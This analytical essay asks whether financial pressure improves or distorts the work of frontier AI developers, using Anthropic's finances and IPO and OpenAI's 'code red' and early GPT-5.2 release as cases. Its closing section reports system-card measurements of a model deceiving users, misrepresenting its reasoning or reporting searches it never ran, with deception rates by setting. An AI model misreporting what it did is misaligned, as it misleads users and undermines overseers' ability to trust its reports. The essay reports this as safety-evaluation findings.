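# Does financial pressure near the AI frontier sharpen or distort how developers perform?

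## The two arguments, and what counts as pressure and performance

OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, spend far more than they earn, and investors cover most of the difference. In early December 2026, OpenAI was struggling to close a $20 billion funding round (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, 2026), while Anthropic had just raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Industry observers disagree about which of these positions leads a company to do better work.

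Some think a company that might run out of money wastes less of it, because it drops its weaker projects and concentrates on what works. Others think the same worry leads it to release models too early, loosen its safety promises and take bets that a company with more secure funding would refuse. *Sharpening* is an effect of pressure that improves a developer's models, products or efficiency without lowering its safety or reliability. *Distortion* is an effect of pressure that leads a developer to make decisions it would judge worse if it had more time or money.

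The dispute is about companies near the *frontier*, the level of the most capable AI models at a given time. A *frontier developer* is a company whose best models are at that level or a few months behind it. *Financial pressure* is the risk that such a company cannot pay for its plans from its revenue, its reserves and the money it is likely to raise. *Competitive pressure* is the risk of losing users, staff or standing to a rival, which even a very rich company can face. Most people who argue about the subject don't distinguish between the two kinds of pressure.

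### The case for sharpening

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, told CNBC on 3 January 2026 that her company's philosophy was to "do more with less", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Criticizes Overspending by Rivals*. Chang and Hsiao's *Anthropic champions efficiency over scale in AI infrastructure race* reports that she accepted that models improve with more computing power, but thought this was only one route to success. Anthropic would focus on better algorithms and data. She warned that a company that bought too much computing power too early might have fixed costs it could not sustain.

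A month earlier Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, had praised a different sort of constraint, the "code red" OpenAI had just declared, an internal alarm under which it put off other projects to improve ChatGPT. "It's a way of forcing company focus," he said in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says 'code red' will force the company to focus* (Nolan, 2025), and he found it refreshing for a company "doing a bazillion things". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer that it was "good to be paranoid" when a competitor threatened, and he expected such alarms once or twice a year for a long time (Fortune, 2025). In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told staff that the company could not let itself be "distracted by side quests". Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise* reports that she called Anthropic's gains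 a "wake-up call".

The simplest way pressure could sharpen performance is by making a company run fewer projects. This probably saves more attention than money. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) roughly estimates that OpenAI spent $250 million generating videos for Sora 2, its social video app, in the app's first months. OpenAI spent around $4 billion running all its models over roughly the last four months of 2025. Cutting Sora would hardly have changed the company's finances, but it would have freed engineers and executives for other work.

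Pressure can also speed up decisions. Altman compared a code red to the start of a pandemic, when early action matters far more than late action. Pressure can also turn a developer toward paying customers, since revenue is the one source of money that does not depend on the mood of investors. Daniela Amodei emphasized that businesses want tools with predictable value and find it costly to switch once they have built a tool into their work.

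The last mechanism is more efficient use of computing power. A team that cannot buy more chips has a strong reason to get more out of the ones it has. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) gives two examples. OpenAI halved the cost of running its models, and the Chinese developer of the Kimi models shipped a new design for the part of the network that relates words to one another. But he credits competition for both, and doesn't mention either company being short of money.

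All these people have an interest in the claim. Amodei was speaking for the company with less money, and it suited her to present that as a method. Lightcap and Simo had to explain lost ground to staff, customers and investors. The technology writer Om Malik argued in om.co's *OpenAI Has New Focus (on the IPO)* (2026) that OpenAI chose Simo's phrases for outsiders while it was courting investors. Malik still thought the disorder at OpenAI was real. The company had housed the Sora team in its research division while the team was launching a consumer product.

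A larger problem is that none of these executives says the danger of running out of money improves performance. Amodei recommends spending less and promising less, which lowers financial pressure as defined above. Lightcap, Altman and Simo are talking about rivals. So the bolder claim, that a precarious balance sheet itself makes a company better, has to be inferred from two milder ones, that thrift helps and that competition helps. Those could both be true even if the bolder claim is false.

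### The case for distortion

Before releasing a model, a developer tests it for ordinary faults and for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. The developer publishes a policy, called a *safety framework*, that sets out which risks it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Testing delays the revenue from a finished model. This makes testing an obvious thing to trim, because the revenue from releasing sooner is nearly certain and immediate, while the harm from a missed fault may never happen or may fall on somebody else.

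Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder to bear, according to Fortune (2026). He added that he thought Anthropic did more safety work than other companies, so his remark partly promotes Anthropic. He was still admitting that safety work and earning revenue compete for the company's time.

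Exploratory research is just as exposed, because it depends on *slack*, meaning money and staff time beyond what current work needs. When OpenAI cut back its side projects, the technology analyst Benedict Evans pointed out that it had tried app platforms, a browser, a social video app, a hardware venture and medical research because it did not know what lasting advantage it had (Evans 2026). These were experiments to find something more durable than a model that others could match. Simo and Evans were describing the same projects, and which of them was right depends on whether one of those experiments would have produced a lasting advantage. Cancelling the experiments makes that impossible to find out.

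In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton reviewed research on how individuals, groups and organisations respond to threats. They proposed that threat narrows the range of information people consider and concentrates control in fewer hands, and that the organisation then does more of what it already knows how to do. This helps if the threat is familiar and the usual response fits it, but if circumstances have changed, the organisation puts more effort into the wrong response.

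Threat rigidity therefore predicts much of the behaviour that Lightcap welcomed, including the shorter list of projects and the quicker decisions from the top. Whether pressure has sharpened or distorted a company's work depends on whether the company has focused on the right thing, so the fact that it has focused is very little evidence either way. A narrow company should do better if the next advance comes from carrying out a known method well, but if the advance comes from an idea that nobody has yet taken seriously, the company has probably cancelled the work that would have led to it.

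The other mechanism, which economists call *gambling for resurrection*, concerns incentives. Suppose a firm owes 100 and holds 80. If it takes no risks, its creditors get the 80 and its owners get nothing. It then finds a project that will either gain 40 or lose 60, with even odds. The project loses 10 on average, so a firm with no debts would refuse it. But the owners of this firm stand to gain from it. If the project succeeds, the firm has 120, pays its debt and leaves them 20. If it fails, the creditors take the remaining 20 and the owners get nothing, as they would have anyway. The owners therefore gain 10 on average, while the creditors' expected payment falls from 80 to 60. Of the 20 the creditors lose, 10 goes to the owners and 10 is the project's average loss.

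Owners can be tempted to gamble even when the firm is solvent. With the same debt and project, they do better by gambling as long as the firm holds less than 140. At 140, they expect 40 whether or not they gamble.

Frontier developers fit this model imperfectly. Their investors mostly hold shares, and shareholders in a company worth a trillion dollars still have a lot to lose. But a developer that has signed a *compute commitment*, a contract to pay for computing capacity in future years regardless of its revenue, has taken on something much like debt. And if a rushed AI system causes harm, part of the loss falls on people who never lent the company money and had no say in the terms.

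Dario Amodei has accused unnamed rivals of "YOLOing" on spending, or betting without regard for the consequences. But according to Fortune (2026), he blamed a failure to understand the risks. Better forecasts could help a company that misjudges a bet, but even perfect ones would not stop a company whose owners gain from a bad bet.

A simpler reason to doubt that scarcity helps is that a developer with too little money cannot train the model at all, though a milder shortage may encourage good habits. Competing at the frontier takes enormous computing power, access to data and a tolerance for long losses, which favours companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*.

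### What a week of delay costs

In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model in stages, starting with trusted partners, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry as You Know It Died Today*. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, objected in an essay excerpted in Willison (2026). Ball wrote that a frontier model costs a great deal to train, and that its developer earns back a significant part of that cost in the few months before rivals catch up and margins shrink. Every week of delay shortens that period. Ball was preparing to join OpenAI that same month, as he discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. His complaint was about a delay imposed by the government, but a developer loses the same time when it delays a release to run more tests.

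In an invented example, a model brings in 3 billion dollars of margin (revenue less running costs) over the 26 weeks before rivals match it, or about 115 million dollars a week if spread evenly. If rivals will match it on the same date whenever it is released, one extra week of testing before release costs the developer about 115 million dollars, and four extra weeks cost about 460 million.

Real figures are not far off. Sevilla and colleagues estimated what OpenAI earned while GPT-5 was its leading model, from 7 August to 11 December 2025. Revenue was about 6 billion dollars and computing costs were about 4 billion, which leaves 2 billion over 18 weeks, or roughly 110 million a week. Delaying GPT-5 by a week would have cost less than this, because the total includes income from older models, which would have continued. OpenAI had spent about 5 billion on research and development in the four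 months before the launch, so the 2 billion covered perhaps two fifths of that. This supports Ball's "significant" part, but it is well short of the whole.

Leads at the top are short. The Chinese article *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (roughly, "the bigger the capital spending, the shorter the lead"; 心怡, 2026) counts 21 changes of leader in 39 months on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. The longest lead lasted five months. Losing first place can also be expensive. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to OpenAI's o3 model at a quarter of the price, OpenAI cut o3's price by 80 per cent.

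Rivals close the window, however, and they close it on rich and poor developers alike. Google would lose the same 115 million dollars in the invented example. But a developer's finances do affect how much the loss hurts. Sevilla and colleagues observe that even a model that never pays for itself can show progress and so help its developer raise funds. For a company in the middle of a difficult funding round, a week's delay may put much more than a week's margin at risk.

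### Runway, and why a large reserve can mislead

A company's *cash burn* is how much more cash it spends than it takes in over a period. Its *runway* is how long its cash will last at the current rate of burn. A hypothetical company with 60 billion dollars that burns 5 billion a month has a runway of 12 months. One with 6 billion that burns 250 million a month has a runway of 24 months, despite having a tenth of the money.

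Even runway can make a developer look safer than it is, because current burn excludes bills that are not yet due. As Dario Amodei explained to Patel in February 2026, a developer has to reserve data centres one or two years ahead, based on a guess about future revenue. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and at that rate might reach $1 trillion. But if the company bought $1 trillion worth of computing and revenue came in at $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Errors in forecasting growth also compound. Two years of tenfold annual growth multiply revenue by 100, while two years of fivefold growth multiply it by 25. A developer that planned for the faster rate and got the slower one would owe the full bill with only a quarter of the revenue it expected.

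By the time of its share sale, Anthropic expected to spend more than 895 billion dollars in the coming years, about 448 billion of it before the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The record 81.3 billion covers less than a fifth of the amount due by 2030. Quarterly revenue of 17 billion gives an *annualised revenue* (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of 68 billion, while the commitments to 2030 average more than 100 billion a year. So Anthropic also needed rapid growth to pay its bills, and its position differed from OpenAI's in December 2026 only in degree.

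### Telling the two pressures apart

One way to separate financial from competitive pressure is to ask what a company would do differently if an investor gave it enough money to cover two years of spending. A company that would still rush its release is responding to rivals, while one that would test for another month or revive a cancelled research project was under financial pressure.

Nobody can run an experiment on OpenAI that separates financial pressure from competitive pressure, and in practice one turns into the other. A developer that loses customers to a rival loses revenue and then has more trouble persuading investors, so within a few months a competitive problem becomes a financial one. It helps somewhat to compare developers that have ample cash with those that don't. Both face the same rivals, so behavior they share is hard to attribute to financial pressure. Comparing a single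 developer's conduct before and after it raises money is also informative, provided its rivals did nothing dramatic in between. Executives' statements are the weakest evidence, because a chief executive will more readily admit to worrying about a competitor than about running out of money.

### Three kinds of performance

"Better work" also needs to be split into three parts. *Capability* is what a developer's models can do, measured by tests the developer did not design and by the length and difficulty of the tasks the models complete. *Commercial results* are revenue, margins and customer retention. *Safety and reliability* cover how thoroughly a developer tests, whether it keeps the promises in its safety framework, and how often its models fail, mislead users or cause harm after release. A single decision can improve one of these and worsen another. For example, releasing a model a month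 early may raise revenue but leave users with faults that another month of testing would have caught.

Good evidence that pressure sharpens performance would be a developer whose models or costs improved after its finances tightened, by more than those of richer rivals over the same period, with no cut in testing and no rise in failures. Models take months to build, so a strong release three weeks after a funding scare was almost finished before the scare, and pressure can at most have changed its release date. Rapid growth on a small budget is weaker evidence, because a talented team may do well with little money when it would have done better with more.

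The best evidence of distortion would be a developer that shortened tests, weakened a commitment or released a model over its own staff's objections because it was short of money. The evidence would be stronger if the developer reversed the decision once it had funds. A bad release alone proves little, because well-funded companies make them too.

The benefits of financial pressure are easier to observe than the harms. Gains from focus show up within a quarter, in sales and test scores that companies readily publish. The harm from neglecting a line of research may take years to appear, and outsiders rarely learn that a developer skipped a test unless something goes wrong. Accounts of how pressure focused a company also come from companies that survived it.

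## Anthropic's growth on less money than its rivals

Anthropic is the best case for the view that financial pressure sharpens developers' performance. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and its first two funding rounds, in 2021 and 2022, raised about $700 million. OpenAI had taken $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, and in January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest roughly $10 billion more. Anthropic opened Claude to the public in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out. A year later, its Claude 3 Opus took first place on LMArena from OpenAI's GPT-4. By May 2026, investors valued Anthropic more highly than OpenAI.

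Dario Amodei said in a February 2026 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that Anthropic's revenue rose from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. These must be annualised figures for the end of each year, since actual revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was only about $2.5 billion. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, has given similar year-end figures for OpenAI. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, puts OpenAI's quarterly revenue in early 2026 at about $5.7 billion, and Your AI Reference (2026) gives the size and valuation of OpenAI's March funding round.

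| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue, end of 2023 | $0.1 billion | $2 billion |
| Annualised revenue, end of 2024 | $1 billion | $6 billion |
| Annualised revenue, end of 2025 | about $9 billion | over $20 billion |
| Actual revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $5.7 billion |
| Largest funding round of 2025 | $13 billion | $40 billion |
| Largest round, first half of 2026 | $65 billion | $122 billion |
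| Valuation at that 2026 round | $965 billion | $852 billion |

OpenAI's revenue was 20 times Anthropic's at the end of 2023 but only a little over twice as large two years later. Anthropic then grew faster, and its annualised revenue reached $30 billion in the spring of 2026, $47 billion around the end of May and more than $65 billion by the end of July. In November the company reported $81 billion and warned that growth might slow (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

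### What the accounts add

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, and that it spent only $482 million on equipment and buildings. Anthropic therefore burned no cash in those six months. Customers were covering its current costs, but it still needed investors to pay for the computing it planned to buy.

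Profit is harder to interpret. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports an operating loss of $693 million for the first half, which combines a loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter with a profit of $974 million in the second. In the third quarter, Anthropic lost $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. That loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, without which the company would have made about $1.4 billion.

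Some headlines reported a far larger loss. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion for nine months, $94 billion of which is an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares. When the company's value rises, the shares it owes lenders are worth more, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss even though no money leaves the company.

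Anthropic has also used up little of what it raised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calculated that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, a net outlay of about $10 billion in over five years (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Tully counts $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, which would put the net outlay at $19 billion. Smalera cites an operating margin near minus 122 per cent for OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, or a loss of about $7 billion. Anthropic's margin in the same quarter was about minus 35 per cent, on revenue only a fifth smaller. Operating losses include pay in shares, so they overstate the cash spent, but that doesn't explain such a large difference between the companies.

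### Why Anthropic chose coding and business customers

People who credit scarcity with this record point to Anthropic's narrow range of work. By June 2026, about 80 per cent of its revenue came from businesses (PitchBook, 2026). Its best-known product, Claude Code, writes and edits software. The company has never offered a video app or an image generator to compete with OpenAI's.

Amodei gave Patel a financial reason for preferring business customers. Their spending is "less fickle than consumer" spending, he said, and the margins are better. Both help a company survive if it misjudges how much computing power it will need. This is the closest any insider comes to saying that the danger of running out of money shaped what Anthropic sells. But in 2026 Amodei was defending his spending plans, not recounting how the company picked its customers in 2023. Competition would also have pushed Anthropic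 toward businesses, because ChatGPT already had the consumer market when Claude arrived. Even a richer Anthropic might have looked for customers elsewhere.

Anthropic's focus on coding looks less like a response to scarcity. Amodei told Patel that AI had progressed about as he expected, but that he might not have predicted "the specific direction of code". He also said that models improve so fast at coding because a program either passes its tests or fails them, so a developer can automatically reward a model for each success, a huge number of times. Any developer has that advantage, whatever its funding.

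Claude Code started as one engineer's experiment in 2024 and spread among Anthropic's staff before the company sold it. Companies in financial trouble tend to cancel exploratory projects like this. Anthropic had enough slack to let someone try it, which fits the view that financial pressure distorts how developers perform.

Amodei's description of the business implies a reason for the short product list. A developer divides its computing power between training new models and serving customers, so a popular video app would take chips from one or the other. Google faces the same trade-off with many more chips. A shortage of computing power probably did matter here, and even a company with plenty of cash can have one because data centres take so long to build.

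### Amodei's bankruptcy calculation

The third choice people attribute to scarcity is caution in buying computing power. Amodei's warning about bankruptcy came from calculating how much computing to reserve for the end of 2027. He started with annualised revenue of about $10 billion at the beginning of 2026. Two more years of tenfold annual growth would take revenue to $100 billion and then $1 trillion, enough to justify an order costing $1 trillion a year. He put the full five-year contract at $5 trillion.

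Fivefold growth would bring in only $250 billion by then, and tenfold growth that arrived a year late would bring in only $100 billion. Amodei concluded that either mistake would bankrupt the buyer.

Amodei suggested a simplified model in which a developer uses half of its computing to train models and the other half to serve customers, with the second half earning three times its cost. Under this model, a smaller order of $300 billion a year can support up to $450 billion of revenue. The table compares the smaller and larger orders in their first year, with computing as the only cost.

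| Revenue available from customers | Order of $1 trillion a year | Order of $300 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion (tenfold growth) | breaks even | gains $150 billion, turns away $550 billion of business |
| $800 billion | loses $200 billion | gains $150 billion, turns away $350 billion of business |
| $250 billion (fivefold growth) | loses $750 billion | loses $50 billion |
| $100 billion (tenfold growth, a year late) | loses $900 billion | loses $200 billion |

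A mistake usually means lost business with the smaller order, but the end of the company with the larger one. Even the smaller order goes badly wrong in the last row, so ordering less reduces the risk of ruin but doesn't remove it. Amodei said he had bought enough to do well if growth was strong, but not enough for another full year of tenfold growth.

So the danger of ruin was a reason for restraint, whereas gambling for resurrection would predict recklessness. That theory applies when a company is so close to failure that its owners have little left to lose. Anthropic's owners held shares that investors valued at $380 billion that same month, and they would have lost all of it if the company had failed.

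Money does seem to have influenced this decision. Amazon planned $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026). Those companies face the same rivals, but they have other businesses that could pay for a mistake, and Anthropic had none. Yet OpenAI, which relied on investors at least as heavily as Anthropic, had announced about $1.4 trillion of computing commitments by November 2025. Since the two companies were in similar positions and did opposite things, financial pressure can't have dictated the response. Amodei's own explanation was that Anthropic had done the sums and some of its rivals hadn't, which attributes the decision more to management than to a lack of money.

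### What buying too little cost

Demand passed the forecast within weeks. Amodei told a developer conference in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth a year but "we saw 80x", and that this was why it had struggled to get enough computing power, VentureBeat reported. The 80 is an annual rate, equivalent to roughly threefold growth in a single quarter (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81). Tenfold annual growth is about 1.8-fold a quarter. A company that started the year at $10 billion and planned for tenfold growth would have prepared for about $18 billion by the spring. Anthropic had customers for $30 billion, about two thirds more.

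New data centres could not open in time to close the gap, so Anthropic turned to SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI. Between May and October it signed two agreements for up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX's computing through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that the agreements cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery and that either side can end them on 90 days' notice from early 2027. A competitor could therefore withdraw a large part of Anthropic's capacity before the new data centres were ready.

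Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter and told investors that it "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under long contracts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, writes that this was largely why the operating margin, excluding pay in shares and the donation charge, fell from 19 to 15 per cent. Four points of margin on revenue of $17 billion come to about $680 million, which is a rough ceiling on the extra cost for the quarter and is small beside the losses in the table. The accounts don't include the business that Anthropic turned away or the research it put off.

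That missing research affects how to interpret the company's efficiency. Anthropic earned about 67 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, and more than two dollars by the second quarter of 2026. Some of that gain may come from learning to do more with less. But Amodei told Patel that in his industry "profitability happens when you underestimated the amount of demand". When more customers turn up than a developer expected, it gives them chips it had meant for research, which raises profit that quarter but may make its next models worse. Anthropic's first operating profit came in exactly the months when it was short of computing power, and by its chief executive's account, that profit came partly from having ordered too little.

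### How much of the rise came with ample money

Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, when its annualised revenue was about $14 billion, and $65 billion more in May. Annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $81 billion in the autumn of 2026. More than nine tenths of that increase came after the February round, and nearly half came after May, when Anthropic was already rich. At the end of June, it held more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026).

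The February and May rounds look more like a result of Anthropic's growth than its cause, so they weaken the case for sharpening less than they first appear to. Anthropic could not have used money raised in February to build the products it sold in March. It had released Claude Code a year earlier and had reserved most of its data centres before the February round closed. The causes of the surge were in place by the end of 2025, when the company had raised at most $46 billion in total.

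Anthropic was not obviously under financial pressure in 2025. It had less money than its rivals, but it had also promised to spend less, and its revenue was growing tenfold a year, so its plans were within its means. Its record is good evidence that thrift helps, but much weaker evidence that a developer gains anything from being close to running out of money.

Anthropic has also had more support than its early funding rounds suggest. Amazon committed $4 billion in 2023 and another $4 billion in 2024, and Google invested as well. Amazon, Google and Microsoft now supply Anthropic's computing, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. Forlini notes that Anthropic warned in the prospectus that these partners might put their own computing needs first. Still, a start-up that can get chips and cash from three of the world's richest companies is better protected than most companies with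 little money. Their support may explain how Anthropic could be patient.

Talent is another possible explanation. Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and several of his co-founders had worked on its early language models, so they knew how to train a frontier model before raising any money.

The product is another possible explanation for Anthropic's growth. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, July 2026) named Anthropic the clear winner in turning AI into profit and credited Claude Code. The accounts fit that explanation. Customers who were already buying from Anthropic a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September 2026. Growth of that sort comes from people using a tool more and more, as software developers did with Claude Code. If coding was the right bet, a richer company that made it would have grown as much, with fewer shortages.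 Scarcity explains the growth only if a richer Anthropic would not have bet on coding, or would have spread itself too thin to succeed at it. That's possible, and OpenAI's many projects make it more plausible, but nothing in Anthropic's own history shows it.

Anthropic's growth slowed once it was rich. Revenue rose 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and 47 per cent in the third, and the increase was smaller in dollars too. This is weak evidence that money harmed the company, because it was only one quarter and Anthropic faced a strong new rival. Mowshowitz offered other explanations for the slowdown: users had disliked several of Anthropic's recent models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and some observers think customers use less AI in the summer. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts also reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. By the autumn, annualised revenue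 was again well above the third quarter's average.

### What the offering changed

Press reports of the public offering differ because they count different things. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, which gives the widely reported $81.3 billion. The banks handling the sale then used their option to buy 147 million more shares, bringing the total to $93.5 billion, of which about $2 billion went to selling shareholders. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of non-voting shares privately to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, as Anthropic (2026) reported when the sale closed. The company therefore received about $117.6 billion before fees, about 45% more than the widely reported figure.

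The valuations differ because the share price moved. The IPO price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Trading opened the next day at $111.50, which briefly put the company above $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The shares closed just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), which valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion.

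Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line, and the offering raised that to about $264 billion. Of the $895 billion it had promised to spend, only $70 billion falls due within a year, which is less than its annualised revenue, and $213.8 billion is conditional or can be cancelled. In the short run, the company is about as financially secure as a frontier developer without a rich parent company can be.

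The danger Amodei described in February comes later. Kahn (2026) observes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that most of the company's bills are fixed, while its customers can leave at any time. The five largest customers bring in about a quarter of revenue, according to Sacra. Anthropic is plainly less restrained than it was in early 2026. Money may have made a careful company less careful, or Anthropic may have responded sensibly to a compute shortage that had forced it to rent from a competitor.

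Late 2026 offers the best test so far because the two companies' financial positions have reversed. Anthropic now has ample cash and OpenAI is struggling to raise it, while both face the same rivals. If financial pressure sharpens developers' performance, OpenAI should gain on Anthropic in model quality and in revenue per dollar of computing without cutting its testing, and Anthropic should drift into side products and waste some of its new capacity. If Anthropic stays focused, its discipline probably came from its managers or customers rather than from having little money.

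Public shareholders could spoil the comparison by adding a different pressure, the demand for good quarterly results. Anthropic has limited their power. A trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of its directors, and the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters. But a falling share price would still make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and keep staff paid largely in shares.

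Timing is the bigger difficulty. A data centre that Anthropic orders with money from the offering will open in late 2027 or 2028, and the models it trains there will come later. Until then, its releases will mostly depend on computing it ordered and research it began before the offering. Its product list could change much sooner, because a side project needs only a few engineers and a manager willing to reassign them.

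## OpenAI's "code red" and the early release of GPT-5.2

Google and Anthropic were both gaining on OpenAI in late 2025. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November and put it into its search engine the same day. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 within a week. Around then, Sam Altman warned OpenAI's staff to expect "rough vibes" and "temporary economic headwinds", according to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*.

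Altman sent the memo declaring the code red on Monday 1 December. AP reported that he wanted ChatGPT to become faster, more reliable and better at adapting to each user. Slashdot's *OpenAI Declares 'Code Red' As Google Catches Up In AI Race* lists advertising, shopping agents, health tools and an assistant called Pulse among the projects he paused. People working on ChatGPT would hold a daily call, and Altman encouraged staff from other teams to join them temporarily. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that he also wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks.

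Altman told staff in the same memo that a new model would come out the following week and that it beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI released that model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1, and released a new image generator five days later. The company planned to end the code red in late January with a second large update, according to Fortune (2025).

### How early was the release?

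Shortly before the launch, The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved GPT-5.2's release up from later in December because of pressure from competitors, according to BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week*. Schechner and colleagues reported that executives overruled some employees who had asked for more time to improve the model.

OpenAI's executives denied that they had rushed the release. Fidji Simo told reporters that the company had been building GPT-5.2 for many months and that it was not a direct response to Gemini 3. The code red had helped, she said, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". As Kahn (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, OpenAI must have finished the model before the memo, because selected business customers had been testing it for several weeks. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer,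 played down the code red. He said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had declared code reds before, when it wanted "this focusing effort on one particular topic". Earlier ones had been about the Chinese developer DeepSeek and about Claude.

Most of these accounts are compatible. Simo was describing how long OpenAI had spent on the model, while the press reports concerned its launch date. OpenAI could not have built the model in the three weeks after Gemini 3 came out, but it could have released a nearly finished model sooner than planned. Altman's memo already gave the following week as the launch date, so OpenAI had probably changed any earlier plan before staff read the memo. Simo could therefore truthfully say that the code red hadn't set the date, even if OpenAI had chosen it in response to Gemini 3.

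The change was also fairly small. If OpenAI had planned to launch before the end of December, it gave up at most 20 days of further work. According to The Verge's report, which TechYes reproduces, OpenAI often moves its launch dates because of technical problems, server capacity or a rival's announcement. The employees' request is better evidence of haste than the dates are, because it came from people who knew the model. But they reportedly wanted time to improve the model, which is different from saying it was unsafe.

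### What GPT-5.2 achieved

OpenAI compared GPT-5.2 with rival models on GDPval, a test OpenAI had designed. Models produce work from 44 occupations, such as spreadsheets and presentations, and expert judges compare it with professionals' work. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. SWE-Bench Pro tests how well models fix problems in real software. Artificial Analysis, an independent company, publishes an index that averages scores from ten tests.

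| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 38.8% (GPT-5) | 70.9% | 53.3% | 59.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 50.8% | 55.6% | 43.3% | 52.0% |
| Artificial Analysis index | 70 | 73 | 73 | 70 |

The rivals' software scores come from *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after “code red” Google threat alert*, and the index scores from *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*. GPT-5.2 led on the tests that OpenAI chose to show reporters, but it only tied with Gemini 3 on the independent index and on Artificial Analysis's separate coding index. GPT-5.2's most impressive gain was on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to resist memorisation, where OpenAI's score rose from 17.6 to 52.9 per cent. Models released in 2026 have since surpassed all these scores.

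OpenAI had caught up with Google within a month, but little of that was due to the code red. GPT-5.2's knowledge cutoff was the end of August 2025, and OpenAI said it had improved every stage of training, including *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text over months. Ten days of extra staff and attention could have helped with little beyond the final adjustments and the launch, where Simo said they did help.

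OpenAI also charged developers 40 per cent more per unit of text than it had for GPT-5.1, according to its *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025). The company said GPT-5.2 still cost less to reach a given quality of work on several tests, because it needed less text.

### What the safety tests found

On launch day OpenAI published a *system card*, a document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and their results. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers two versions of the model: Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, and Instant, which replies quickly. OpenAI tested Thinking for *deception*, meaning answers that misrepresent the model's reasoning or what it has done, such as reporting the results of a search it never ran.

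| Situation | Deception rate, GPT-5.1 Thinking | Deception rate, GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT use | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Harder prompts based on ChatGPT use | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Web browsing tool that returns errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |
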